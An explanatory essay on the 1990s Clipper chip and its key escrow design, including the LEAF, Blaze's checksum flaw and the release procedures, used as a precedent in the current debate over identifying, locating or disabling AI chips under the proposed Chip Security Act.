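# The Clipper chip and key escrow as a precedent for lawful access to AI chips

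## The Clipper chip, key escrow and the proposal to identify AI chips

The Clipper chip was an encryption chip that the United States government announced in April 1993 and had abandoned by about 1996. It scrambled telephone calls so that an eavesdropper heard only noise, but two federal agencies would hold the keys, and police with a court order could use them to listen. The chip returned to political debate in August 2025, when David Reber, chief security officer of Nvidia, the leading designer of chips for training and running AI models, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He cited Clipper as the reason AI chips must have no government controls built into them.

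Reber was responding to two governments. Members of the US Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act that May to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, the Cyberspace Administration of China had demanded documents about a remote "kill switch" that it believed Nvidia had hidden in the H20, a chip for the Chinese market.

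Almost everyone in the dispute now refers to Clipper. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, a policy group, cites it against the Chip Security Act. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, lists "Clipper Chip 2.0" among the myths about it. The think tank CNAS (2024) treats Clipper as a warning even though it wants public money for research on governance features in AI chips. They disagree about what Clipper is a warning against. The disagreement is sharpest over giving an AI chip an identity that stays hidden in ordinary use but that a government can uncover, an idea closer to Clipper's design than anything in the Act.

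### Keys, wiretaps and escrow

Encryption turns a message into gibberish using a fixed procedure, the cipher, and a secret number, the key. Anyone with the key can reverse the procedure, while others have to guess the key. Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, used keys of 80 binary digits, which allowed 2^80 possible keys, or a little over a million billion billion. Two secure telephones agree on a new key, called the session key, at the start of each call and discard it when the callers hang up, so a thief who learns today's key still cannot decrypt yesterday's call.

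Encrypted telephones make wiretaps less useful to the police. A wiretap order is a judge's permission to intercept a particular suspect's communications, and it lets investigators get the signal from the telephone company. If the telephones have encrypted the call, investigators cannot decrypt it without the session key, which exists only inside the two telephones.

When a buyer and seller do not fully trust each other, the buyer can leave money in escrow with a third party, who releases it once the seller has delivered. Key escrow does the same with decryption keys. Session keys change too often to deposit one by one, so Clipper's designers chose to deposit each chip's unit key, a permanent secret number unique to that chip. Two federal agencies, acting as escrow agents, would each hold one part of the unit key, and neither part was useful alone. With every call, the chip also sent a short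 block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), from which someone with the unit key could recover that call's session key.

### From announcement to withdrawal

The Clinton administration announced the chip in April 1993. On 9 February 1994 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for federal agencies, published the *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) for government telecommunications. The standard referred to the Skipjack cipher and the method of making the LEAF but didn't describe them, because both were classified. Later in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, published a flaw in the escrow system. The plan had failed by about 1996, and the only significant buyer of Clipper telephones had been the Department of Justice. The National Security Agency, which had invented Skipjack, declassified it in June 1998, and NIST formally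 withdrew the standard on 19 October 2015.

Blaze found that a user could keep Clipper's strong encryption while sending a LEAF that was useless to the police. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law and a commentary in CyberScoop both wrongly describe the flaw as one that let unauthorised parties in through the government's means of access. The flaw is good evidence about whether owners can cheat a system of this kind. It is much weaker evidence about whether outsiders will steal the keys, and that concern needs support from other cases.

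### Attestation and openable identity

The proposal for AI chips starts from attestation, a technique already in commercial use. Attestation relies on digital signatures. A device signs with a private key that stays inside it, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor, the manufacturer fuses keys into the chip at the factory (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Suppose a company rents such a chip over the internet and wants to know that it is real. The company sends a fresh random number, and the chip returns a signed report on its firmware and settings that includes the number, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The company then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and the report against a list of approved software. If everything matches, it has evidence that the chip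 is genuine and in a known state. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how much one trusts the hardware vendor's attestation infrastructure, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes.

In this simple form of attestation, every chip signs with its own key, so anyone who sees two reports signed with the same key knows that the same chip made both. A customer, a rival or a foreign agency could collect such reports and work out a good deal about who runs how much hardware.

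An openable identity is meant to remove that side effect for everybody except one designated body, the opening authority. Its main ingredient, a cryptographic technique called group signatures, has existed since 1991, and the scheme would work roughly as follows. At the factory, each chip receives its own secret credential, and a registry records the chip's serial number and buyer. When a verifier sends the chip a random number, the chip replies with a signature that can be checked against a single public key, which is the same for every registered chip in the world. The reply also contains the chip's serial number, encrypted so that only the opening authority can read it, and a mathematical proof that the encrypted number belongs to a registered chip. The verifier learns only that the chip is genuine and registered, and cannot tell whether two replies came from the same chip. If a court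 or an agreed procedure permits it, the opening authority decrypts the serial number and looks up the buyer.

The verifier receives the equivalent of a sealed envelope, with a guarantee that there is a name inside. A protocol with this guarantee is called identity escrow.

Openable identity for AI chips is more an idea combining existing parts than a worked-out product. Ansari's catalogue of twenty hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI computation does not include it. The closest mechanisms are a registry of uniquely numbered chips, which Ansari rates as a near-term prospect, and remote attestation, which builds on commercial technology but needs more research before it could withstand a hostile state with physical access to the chip.

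### What a regulator would gain and what an owner would risk

Regulators are interested in chips because chips are hard to copy and few companies make them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contrasts chips with data and algorithms, which people can duplicate and send anywhere.

Smuggling is the more immediate reason to give chips an identity that a government can open. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have moved them through third countries. In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, and the case gave the Chip Security Act new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). An investigator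 who encountered a suspect chip over a network could ask the opening authority to identify it, and the registry would show who had bought it and who should still have it.

The other reason is hidden training. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but Ansari points out that regulators have only the developers' own figures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that chips can sign certificates about the work they do, but that these certificates give no information about a cluster its owner never declared. Openable identity would help only in part. It could link chips found in a rented cluster to their registered buyers, but a chip that never answers a verifier produces no envelope to open. The scheme therefore depends on some reason for chips to attest regularly, such as a cloud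 customer who insists on it or a rule that requires it.

Owners have reasons to resist. O'Gara and colleagues, who favour research on such mechanisms, list leaks of trade secrets, state surveillance, and too much control for whoever oversees the system. They add that armed forces also use AI chips, and that spies target information about those chips. An openable identity keeps the content of an owner's work private, but a body that opened identities in bulk could learn how many chips a company or ministry had and where the chips it bought had gone. For an owner outside the United States, that body might answer to a foreign government.

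### Reading, identifying, locating and disabling

People in this dispute often use "access" or "control" to mean any of four different powers. Reading means recovering the content of data, which was the purpose of Clipper. Identifying means learning which individual chip a chip is. Locating means learning roughly where a chip is, and disabling means stopping or slowing it remotely.

Location verification doesn't require reading the owner's data. In the method that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a server at a known place sends a challenge to the chip and times the reply. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server, and measurements from several servers narrow the area down. One way of disabling chips also works without reading the data. The chip needs a cryptographic licence that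 is renewed periodically, and without a new one it shuts down or runs at a reduced speed, which is 1 per cent of normal performance in one design that Ansari reviews.

Still, the four are not fully independent. In the timing method, each chip signs its reply with its own private key, so whoever runs the server learns which chip answered as well as where it is. A licence has to name its device, or an owner could use it on many chips, so switching off a particular chip requires telling it apart from the rest. The usual designs for locating and disabling chips therefore depend on identifying them, and an owner can reasonably worry that somebody will later add an off-switch to a chip with a built-in identity. A government could still know a chip's serial number without being able to find the chip, stop it or read what is on it. Clipper combined two of the powers, since the LEAF contained the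 chip's serial number along with the encrypted session key.

The law so far requires much less than the argument about Clipper might suggest. American export controls restrict who may receive advanced chips, but they require none of the four powers and, as Ansari notes, provide no way to check where a chip went after its sale. The Chip Security Act would require a check on diversion, which comes closest to the power of locating. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers as possible methods. In the bill, "attestation" means a company's periodic statement that all its chips are accounted for, not a signature from the chip.

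The Act has moved away from disabling chips. The bill that Representative Bill Foster first described to Reuters would have covered both tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version offered for the annual defence bill, does not direct the Secretary of Commerce to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. It does permit the Secretary to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. This record would identify chips openly, from information that companies supply, with no hidden identity to unlock.

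As of mid-November 2026 the Act was still a proposal, one of three chip-security bills that might go into the Senate's defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A separate measure, the AI Kill Switch Act, does concern disabling, but of AI systems rather than chips. A commentary in CyberScoop compares it to Clipper but acknowledges that the comparison has limits.

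### Four views of the precedent

Reber argues that any government access built into hardware is a weakness that others will eventually exploit, and that Clipper was therefore wrong in principle. Defenders of lawful access reply that Clipper was poorly designed and poorly regulated, and that engineers and legislators could do both jobs properly. A third group accepts the case against reading people's messages but denies that it applies to identifying chips, because identifying a chip reveals its serial number and no content. Others blame the fact that a single government held the keys, and would divide the power to identify chips among several countries so that none could use it alone.

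They disagree on four questions. The first is whether a chip's owner can remove the identifying field or forge it, as Blaze forged the LEAF. The second is whether the key holders can be trusted to protect the keys from theft and not use them too freely. The third is whether a legal mandate can achieve the adoption that the government failed to get from buyers in the 1990s. The fourth is whether customers abroad will accept a chip that another country's government can identify if they can buy one without that feature elsewhere.

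## How the Clipper chip gave the government access

The government could listen to calls without weakening Clipper's cipher. Its access relied on a block of data that every chip sent with every call, a secret key that the government had put inside each chip, and floppy disks, kept in locked safes, that officials could use to rebuild that key.

### The standard and the chips

NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (FIPS 185, 1994) applied to voice, fax and computer data that was sent over telephone circuits and that federal agencies considered sensitive but unclassified. Its use was voluntary for both agencies and private firms. A conforming device had to encrypt and decrypt with the same 80-bit session key and create a Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), which had to be transmitted unaltered and without further encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA) held the classified specifications,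 and manufacturers needed its approval.

Skipjack scrambles each 64-bit block of a message in 32 rounds controlled by the key. Its key is 24 bits longer than that of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher federal agencies were already using for such data, so an attacker trying every key would have about 17 million times as many to test.

According to a government fact sheet that Stewart (1993) passed on in *clip.txt on NIST ftp*, the NSA specified the chip's functions, a contractor named Mykotronx designed the logic, and VLSI, Inc. fabricated the silicon. Mykotronx then wrote a serial number, a unit key, the family key and control software into memory that could be written only once. The chip was useless until this was done. *Notes on key escrow meeting with NSA* (Blaze, 1994), which records a briefing at AT&T's Bell Labs, reports that part of Skipjack itself was also added at this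 stage, inside a secure vault, so that a factory without security clearance could make the chips. The NSA's staff thought that the chip's tamper resistance could be defeated, but only with the resources of a national laboratory, and that anyone with that much money could design an equally strong cipher instead.

AT&T put the chip into the TSD-3600, a box that plugged in between a telephone's handset and its base. When the callers pressed a button, the two boxes exchanged public values from which each could compute the same session key, though an eavesdropper who saw those values could not. A later chip, Capstone, did this key exchange itself and added digital signatures. It was built into a card for personal computers, which the NSA first called Tessera and later Fortezza. The Defense Department was to use the card first for secure email. *Report of the NIST Workshop on Key Escrow Encryption*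 (Oldehoeft, 1994) lists June 1994 prices of about $15 for a Clipper chip and $90 for a Capstone chip, in lots of 10,000.

### What stayed secret and what outsiders saw

NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) gives the government's reason for keeping the Skipjack cipher secret. If Skipjack were public, a company could sell telephones that used it without the escrow feature, and the police would be unable to decrypt the calls. Secrecy preserved police access to calls but didn't make the cipher harder to break.

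Buyers had to trust a cipher they could not examine, designed by the NSA, an agency that also breaks ciphers. NIST therefore invited eleven outside experts to study the cipher, Skipjack, on condition that they obtained security clearances and published their conclusions without the details. Five accepted, and they published their findings in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993). At a three-day meeting in June 1993, Skipjack's designer explained the complete algorithm and the reason for each feature to them, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team presented that team's results. NSA staff also briefed them on the LEAF, how the keys would be made and how the chips resisted tampering.

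The reviewers ran statistical tests on an NSA supercomputer and found no correlation between the encrypted output and either the key or the original message. They also looked for ways to use differential cryptanalysis, an attack that tracks how small changes in the input change the output, and found none faster than trying every key. Skipjack's key is 24 bits longer than DES's. Assuming the cost of computing halves every 18 months, the reviewers calculated that it would be 24 × 1.5 = 36 years before trying every Skipjack key cost as little as trying every DES key did in 1993.

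Brickell and colleagues said they had no time for an evaluation on the NSA's scale, so they concentrated on the agency's own design and testing process. Their findings covered only the cipher. They put off a report on the whole system because parts of the escrow arrangements did not exist yet. They dated the interim report 28 July 1993, and NIST (1993) proposed the standard the next day. When members of the public later complained that they had too little information to comment on, NIST replied in part that independent experts had examined the algorithm. Those experts had examined Skipjack, but the flaw that Matt Blaze published in 1994 was in the LEAF, which their findings did not cover.

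The reviewers' confidence in Skipjack held up fairly well. After the NSA declassified the cipher in June 1998, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) reported on their first week of work in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*. Their main result was a fast attack on a version without three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations, a simple way of combining bits. It is a little disconcerting that such a small change made such a large difference, but the attack did not break the real cipher.

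### Inside the Law Enforcement Access Field

*Key Escrowing Today*, by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, gives the fullest account of the LEAF and the escrow system. Both were insiders, Denning as one of the five reviewers and Smid as manager of the escrow programme at NIST. The LEAF had three parts, totalling 128 bits.

| Part of the LEAF | Length | Keys needed to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Session key for the call, encrypted under the chip's unit key | 80 bits | Family key, then unit key |
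| Serial number of the chip | 32 bits | Family key |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Family key |

At the start of a call, the sending chip encrypted the session key with its unit key. It then added its serial number and the checksum, encrypted all 128 bits with the family key and transmitted the result. The session key was therefore encrypted twice and the serial number only once.

The lengths of the serial number and checksum changed during the design. The fact sheet that Stewart passed on in April 1993 gives a 25-bit serial number, enough for about 34 million chips, and a 23-bit checksum. The final version had a 32-bit serial number, enough for about 4.3 billion chips, but the total length stayed the same, so the checksum shrank to 16 bits. A random block of data has a 1 in 8.4 million chance of matching a 23-bit checksum and a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching a 16-bit one. This change made the field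 128 times easier to fake by guessing, the method Blaze later used.

The people on the call did not need the LEAF, because both telephones already had the session key. The receiving chip could not have extracted the key from the LEAF anyway, because it did not have the sender's unit key. A caller therefore had no reason to send the LEAF and possibly a good reason to leave it out. To prevent callers from omitting it, the designers made the Clipper chip refuse to decrypt a call until it had received a valid LEAF for that session. A caller who simply deleted the field could not hold a conversation with an ordinary Clipper telephone.

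The receiving chip contained the family key, so it could remove a LEAF's outer layer and read the checksum, which it used to tell whether the LEAF was valid. The formula for the checksum was secret, but *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes experiments on a Tessera card that revealed what went into it. The chip rejected a LEAF if Blaze changed any single bit, took it from a call with a different session key, or paired it with the wrong initialisation vector, a starting value that the sender transmits at the beginning of a session. The checksum must therefore have depended on the session key and the starting value, both of which the receiver knew.

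The receiver could not check the two parts of the block that the police needed. It had no record of the other chip's serial number or unit key, so it could not tell whether the serial number was right or whether the 80 encrypted bits contained the session key. A block with a matching checksum would pass even if the other two parts held meaningless data.

### How two agencies held one key

Each unit key was the XOR of two components, one for each escrow agent. XOR compares two strings of binary digits position by position, and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Here it is with eight digits instead of 80:

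10110010 XOR 01101100 = 11011110

Suppose the unit key is 11011110, and a burglar steals the component 10110010 from one agency's safe. The burglar learns nothing about the unit key if a computer chose the components at random. The unit key would be 00000000 if the other component were 10110010, and 11111111 if it were 01001101. Each of the 256 possible unit keys goes with exactly one possible value of the missing component, so all 256 are equally likely.

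Splitting the key into two 40-bit halves would have been much less secure. A thief who stole one half would have had only 2^40 possibilities left to try, about a trillion, which was within reach of a determined attacker. Stealing one XOR component would still have left all 2^80 possibilities.

The agencies generated the keys together in a vault of the kind the government uses for its most sensitive intelligence work. According to Denning and Smid, officers from both agencies brought disks with random seeds and then typed in arbitrary characters. A workstation used these inputs to produce a stream of random numbers. It took one number as a chip's unit key and another as the first component, and XORed the two to get the second component. It then encrypted both components under another key, to which each agency had contributed half, so that neither agency alone could read even the component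 in its own safe.

A programming machine wrote the unit key, serial number and family key onto each chip, at about 120 chips an hour. If one agency's only officer in the room had to step out, everybody left, and officers from both agencies had to unlock the door again. At the end of the session, the officers ran a program that erased the keys from the workstation, then took the components away on floppy disks sealed in numbered packages that would show any tampering. By March 1994 they had escrowed the keys of 17,000 chips, according to Oldehoeft.

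The precautions were elaborate, but they departed in one respect from the published standard, in which NIST had required each escrow agent to generate its own key component independently. In the vault, a single workstation generated both components and held the complete unit key of every chip in the batch. Splitting the keys protected them once they were in the safes, but not from a flaw or a hidden program in the workstation. According to Blaze's notes, the NSA chose this approach because it preferred to generate keys in software, which auditors could check for correct operation. Loading the two halves in separate facilities was possible with Capstone but not with Clipper, and would have cost more.

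### A wiretap from start to finish

Suppose that in mid-1994 the FBI has a court order to tap a suspect's telephone. The telephone company sends the signal over a leased line to a monitoring room. The agents there suspect that the call is encrypted, so they route the line through the government's only decrypt processor, a prototype. It is a personal computer with a special circuit board that will not start without a physical key.

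The computer first needs the family key, which is also split into two components. Two officials called Family Key Agents each keep one, and their representatives insert the disks. The computer XORs the components, finds the LEAF from each end of the call and removes the outer layer. It then displays the serial numbers of both chips, so the FBI doesn't have to know beforehand which chip the suspect owns.

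The investigators now send a request with the suspect's chip number to both escrow agents. At each agency, two officers open a safe with two locks, copy the key component for that chip onto a fresh disk and carry it to the monitoring room. They check that the computer's serial number matches the one in the request, load their disks and enter the wiretap's expiration date. The computer decrypts the two components and XORs them to form the unit key. It uses the unit key to decrypt the session key from the LEAF, then uses the session key to decrypt the conversation.

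Agents can use the same unit key to decrypt calls they recorded while waiting for it and to follow later calls almost as they happen. The government hoped to automate the deliveries and cut the wait to two hours. Both ends of a call use the same session key, so the suspect's unit key is enough to decrypt the other person's side too.

A unit key did not expire, so it could decrypt any recorded call that the chip had ever made or would make. Limiting its use to the period of the court order depended on the rules and on an officer, who had to give the command to erase the key when the wiretap ended. The escrow agents expected confirmation and would alert the Justice Department if none arrived. According to Blaze's notes, the NSA was also considering having a central office open the LEAF and send the police only the session key, so that they could decrypt only the calls they asked about.

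According to Denning and Smid, the prototype computer and the manual procedures for delivering keys were in place by June 1994, but the escrow agents had not yet released a key for a real investigation.

### The identity opened before the contents

Investigators had to identify the chip before they contacted the escrow agents, because the agents filed their key components by serial number. Clipper therefore already had the kind of identity some people now want for AI chips, one that a government could read but ordinary users could not. The government could read it with the family key, so the two escrow agents protected only the contents of the communication.

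A chip's serial number had much weaker protection than the contents of its calls. To decrypt a suspect's calls, investigators needed two outside agencies to release the components of the unit key for each chip. To identify a chip, they needed the family key, which in early 1994 was the same for every chip. Once the family key was loaded, the decrypt processor could display the serial number of any Clipper chip on any line connected to it. Two officers from each agency accompanied the components of a unit key to the monitoring room, whereas one copy of each component of the family key went to the chip-programming facility by overnight mail.

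The LEAF's cryptography made this worse. The NSA told Blaze that the LEAF used only secret-key methods, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. Every chip needed the family key to encrypt its own LEAF, so every chip contained the key that could identify all the others. A foreign intelligence service would want that key to identify other people's telephones, whatever cipher it used for its own. The NSA's argument that a laboratory capable of opening a chip could design its own cipher does not address this risk. The group signatures proposed for openable identity avoid the problem, because each chip would encrypt its serial number with a public key that cannot decrypt it.

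Safeguards included a secured room for the decrypt processor, a family key split into two parts, and a legal requirement that agents have authorisation before tapping a line. In an ordinary wiretap, agents already knew whose line it was, so they may have learned little from the serial number. They would have learned more if the suspect had taken the box to a hotel, since the same number on a second line would connect the two. Anyone who collected LEAFs in bulk would have learned a great deal from the serial numbers.

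The White House announced Clipper on 16 April 1993. By 21 April, Shapiro (1993) had called the family key perhaps the largest weakness in the scheme in *The Family Key*, a message to the Cypherpunks mailing list. He argued that the NSA knew the key and could use it to follow the traffic of every Clipper device, which often reveals more than the conversations do. He added that he was not sure he was right. Denning and Smid later wrote that the Family Key Agents generated the key's components, which leaves open whether the NSA had a copy.

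Phil (1993), in *Re*, a reply on the same list, pointed out that American courts gave little protection to information from pen registers, devices that record the numbers a telephone dials but no speech. He would not have been surprised if courts had let the police use the chip's number however they liked, without a warrant. Figures in Blaze's notes suggest why that mattered. In 1992 there were 10,000 pen registers in the United States and only 919 authorised wiretaps, which had more legal conditions attached. Wiretaps also took far more staff time, so the law cannot explain the whole difference.

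### The rules for releasing keys

The Justice Department sponsored the escrow system, the NSA developed it, and the FBI was to be its first user. The Attorney General chose the two escrow agents, NIST and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division, both in the executive branch, like the FBI. NIST estimated that the system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components* (1994) set the conditions for releasing a key. The department issued them on 4 February, five days before NIST published the standard. It wrote separate versions for federal criminal wiretaps, state wiretaps and surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. All three required a written certification that gave the source of the legal authority for the wiretap, the date it ended, and the numbers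 of the chip and the decrypt processor. On receiving it, each escrow agent "shall release the necessary key component".

The escrow agents did not see the court order. Froomkin (1995) points out in *The Metaphor Is the Key*, a legal analysis of Clipper, that they had no duty to make their own inquiries about the certification. One of the Skipjack reviewers told Blaze and his colleagues that the order was withheld because an agent who saw it could work out which chip belonged to which person. This was a sensible precaution against prying by escrow officers, and it shows that somebody involved regarded the link between a chip and its owner as sensitive. But it also meant that the agents could not check whether the chip in the request was connected to the suspect in the order, so an investigator who submitted the number of somebody else's chip would still have received its key.

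A prosecutor was supposed to check each request for a key, but the timing differed between state and federal cases. In a state case, the principal prosecuting attorney had to submit the request personally. In a federal case, the investigating agency could submit it, and a government lawyer confirmed it "as soon thereafter as practicable". The escrow agents had to release the key components when the certification arrived, so a federal agency could be using the key before any lawyer had confirmed the request. Afterwards, the Justice Department had to verify in each federal case that a wiretap authorisation existed and that the agency's ability to decrypt had ended. For state cases, it was allowed to ask for this information but not required to.

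Each version of the procedures ends with a paragraph saying that they create no rights for the people whose calls the government intercepts, and that a failure to follow them is no basis for a motion to suppress, which is a defendant's request that the court exclude evidence. The paragraph covers only evidence "lawfully acquired", so a defendant could still challenge a wiretap that had no valid court order. But if the order was valid, the recordings could go before the jury even if the escrow agents had released the key without a proper certification.

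The victim of an illegal wiretap had few other remedies. Froomkin concludes that the victim could sue whoever carried it out, but apparently not the escrow agents, even if they had been negligent or ignored their own procedures. The procedures were not a law or a formal regulation. The Attorney General could change them at any time without telling the public, and a president could secretly order the agents to hand over keys without breaking any rules about keys. In 1994 Representative George Brown introduced a bill that would have let people sue the government over wilful, unauthorised disclosure of a key component, but Congress adjourned soon afterwards without enacting it.

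## The case against any government access built into hardware

Congress could have fixed many of the faults in Clipper's rules by passing a better law. Many cryptographers thought Clipper would still have been unsafe. They believed that built-in government access makes a device less secure for everyone who owns one, even if the engineers are skilled and the officials honest. Civil-liberties groups agree, and usually object to the surveillance as well. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) has called key escrow "key surrender" since the 1990s, and wrote in 2015 that built-in access mechanisms "do not work, and they make us less safe". Nvidia made the same argument in August 2025.

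The technical case comes mainly from three papers by overlapping groups of cryptographers and security engineers, including Whitfield Diffie, who co-invented public-key cryptography, and Matt Blaze, who found the flaw in Clipper. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) examined the schemes that followed Clipper. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) answered the FBI director, James Comey, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, who wanted police with a warrant to be able to read encrypted messages. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) examined software that searches phones for illegal pictures.

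### How access for the police weakens a device

An eavesdropper on an encrypted call has to break the cipher or get into one of the telephones, and the owners can at least protect their telephones. If the police must also be able to decrypt the call, there is another way in that the owners can't close. They also aren't supposed to know when somebody uses it. Abelson and colleagues pointed out in 1997 that this secrecy removes the best defence against a mistaken or fraudulent release of a key, the vigilance of the key's owner.

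Government access requires somebody to keep the keys, often for years. A thief who steals the escrowed keys can hear everybody's calls, rather than just those on one telephone, so the keys become more valuable with every device sold. Escrow also removes forward secrecy, the protection that telephones give to old calls by discarding each session key. If the police can decrypt old calls with a stored key, a thief who steals that key can too.

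Clipper's designers split each unit key between two agencies to make theft harder. According to the 1997 paper, splitting a key at least doubles the cost of holding it, and thieves can still target the complete key when somebody reassembles it for the police. American regulations at the time also required escrow agents to answer a government request within two hours, day or night. Engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or divide them among several people, but Abelson and colleagues argued in 2015 that the demand for rapid access makes both precautions impractical.

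The systems needed to give governments access bring their own bugs. In 1997 there were more than 17,000 police agencies in the United States and over 800 encryption products worldwide. For each request, a recovery centre would have to check the officer, the court order, the target and the dates, then recover the key, send it securely to the right people and keep a record. Much simpler systems go wrong, and "Keys Under Doormats" (2015) gives the example of the Needham–Schroeder protocol, a method for secure communication published in 1978, in which Gavin Lowe found a security flaw 17 years later.

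Manufacturers can usually fix a software bug by sending out an update, but hardware is harder to correct. A company required to unlock its phones for the police would probably have to change their security hardware or the software that drives it. Fixing mistakes in hardware that customers already own is "expensive and often infeasible", according to Abelson and colleagues. Bad decisions can last a long time even in software. American export rules in the 1990s led companies to support weak encryption on the web, and some websites were still vulnerable because of it in 2015, about fifteen years after the government relaxed the rules.

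Dangerous people have the strongest reason to avoid a system that the police can open, which weakens the argument that catching them would justify these drawbacks. An American criminal could buy encryption software from Russia, for example. Most of the people still using the weaker devices would be those the police had no reason to watch.

### Judgements, demonstrations and past failures

The 1997 paper is mainly an engineering judgement. It set aside the details of particular schemes and considered what any scheme would need to give governments fast, secret access to readable data around the world. It concluded that building one securely was "beyond the experience and current competency of the field". This was a strong claim from people well placed to make it, but it was about engineering in 1997, and engineering can improve.

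Abelson and colleagues' point about forward secrecy is closer to a proof. If a key that decrypts old calls still exists, anyone who obtains the key and the recordings can decrypt those calls, however carefully the system is designed. This shows that access weakens security, but not whether the access is worth that loss. They confined themselves to technical questions and declined to endorse or condemn any particular law or product.

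By 2015, critics of government access had more failures to cite. Intruders had used the interception features in a Greek telephone network to listen to the prime minister and about a hundred other senior people. Cases like this are good evidence that outsiders will exploit access meant for the police, but weaker evidence about key escrow, because the intruders misused wiretapping equipment and did not need to steal stored keys.

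In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years no more than 40 per cent of wiretaps would be intelligible, and possibly none. This did not happen, and Abelson and colleagues argue that the police now have better surveillance than they had then. That weakens the claim that access was necessary, but it is weak evidence about whether a particular access system would be secure.

Neither Comey nor Cameron had published a design that anyone could test, so *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) ends with a long list of questions. They include who would pay if the keys leaked, whether independent experts could examine the design, and which other countries could demand access if the United States could. The paper calls on legislators to reject any proposal that lacks a concrete design and adequate answers. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want access and leaves open whether anyone could meet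 it.

The 2021 paper is the most useful of the three for thinking about AI chips because it concerns a scheme that left encryption intact. Apple had proposed that its phones compare photos to be uploaded to iCloud with a list of digital fingerprints of known child sexual-abuse images. Apple would learn nothing about a customer's matches until there were at least thirty, and an employee would then check them. An image could go on the list only if child-safety organisations in two jurisdictions had supplied it.

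Experiments support part of the case against this scheme. Researchers extracted a version of Apple's fingerprinting function from its phones in about two weeks. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, others had made different images with matching fingerprints, which could have flooded Apple with false alarms. A separate study of the same kind of technique found that almost imperceptible changes could make a scanner miss 99.9 per cent of the images tested. These attacks show how much an opponent can learn from having the device, but they were specific to image matching and don't show that a cryptographic identity would be easy to beat.

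Abelson and colleagues also expected governments to demand that Apple search for other material, and they thought Apple's safeguards would not prevent this. Two friendly governments, such as Russia and Belarus, could submit the same list, and Apple could lower the threshold of thirty whenever it liked. Apple had already given in to governments on other matters, for instance by moving its Chinese customers' iCloud data to data centres run by a state-owned company.

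There was a precedent for this forecast. In 2009 China required personal computers to come with Green Dam, a program advertised as a pornography filter. It also searched for political and religious terms such as "Falun Gong" and reported them to the authorities. A bug let any website the user visited take over the computer. One badly written program from an authoritarian state doesn't prove that Apple's would have gone the same way, but Green Dam did have both of the feared problems, a hidden purpose and a new security hole.

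### Blaze's verdict on Clipper

Blaze, who discovered how to fake the LEAF's checksum, did more than most people to discredit Clipper. But he wrote in 2011 that key escrow would probably have failed even if nobody had been able to fake the checksum. The government would still have had to protect a growing database of keys that eavesdroppers badly wanted, and to persuade people to pay for the chip. By the 1990s a manufacturer could often add encryption to a product in software for almost nothing, whereas AT&T's Clipper telephone device cost more than $1,000. Blaze thought the market would never have accepted the extra cost, even if the problems of trust and technology had been solved.

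Blaze also doubted that the police had lost much. In 2010 they encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never prevented them from getting the evidence. His explanation was that investigators could usually find the unencrypted data, or the keys, on a computer somewhere. The figures come from before end-to-end encrypted messaging became common, and they omit wiretaps that investigators didn't request because they expected them to fail. But they support his view that the government had overestimated the danger in the 1990s.

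The security half of this verdict applies easily to AI chips, because an authority that could identify chips would have a valuable secret to protect, and so would whoever kept the registry of buyers. The argument about cost is much weaker. Clipper users had to buy a special chip for a job that software could do, but a company that wants to train a large AI model has to buy chips anyway, and some of those chips already contain the keys and circuits for attestation. Adding an openable identity would cost something, but nobody could avoid that cost by switching to free software.

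### Nvidia's version of the argument

The title of Nvidia's August 2025 statement rejects backdoors, kill switches and spyware, as though the same objection ruled out all three. Most of the text is about switching chips off remotely, which Nvidia compares to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. The comparison fits a kill switch but not a serial number that a court can uncover, which is more like a number plate. Nvidia does not discuss identifying chips in the statement.

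Nvidia gets Clipper's date and basic design right, but the record does not support its claim that flaws could let "malicious parties" tamper with "the software". Blaze didn't alter the card he experimented on or its software, and the flaw he found let owners escape surveillance but did not let outsiders in.

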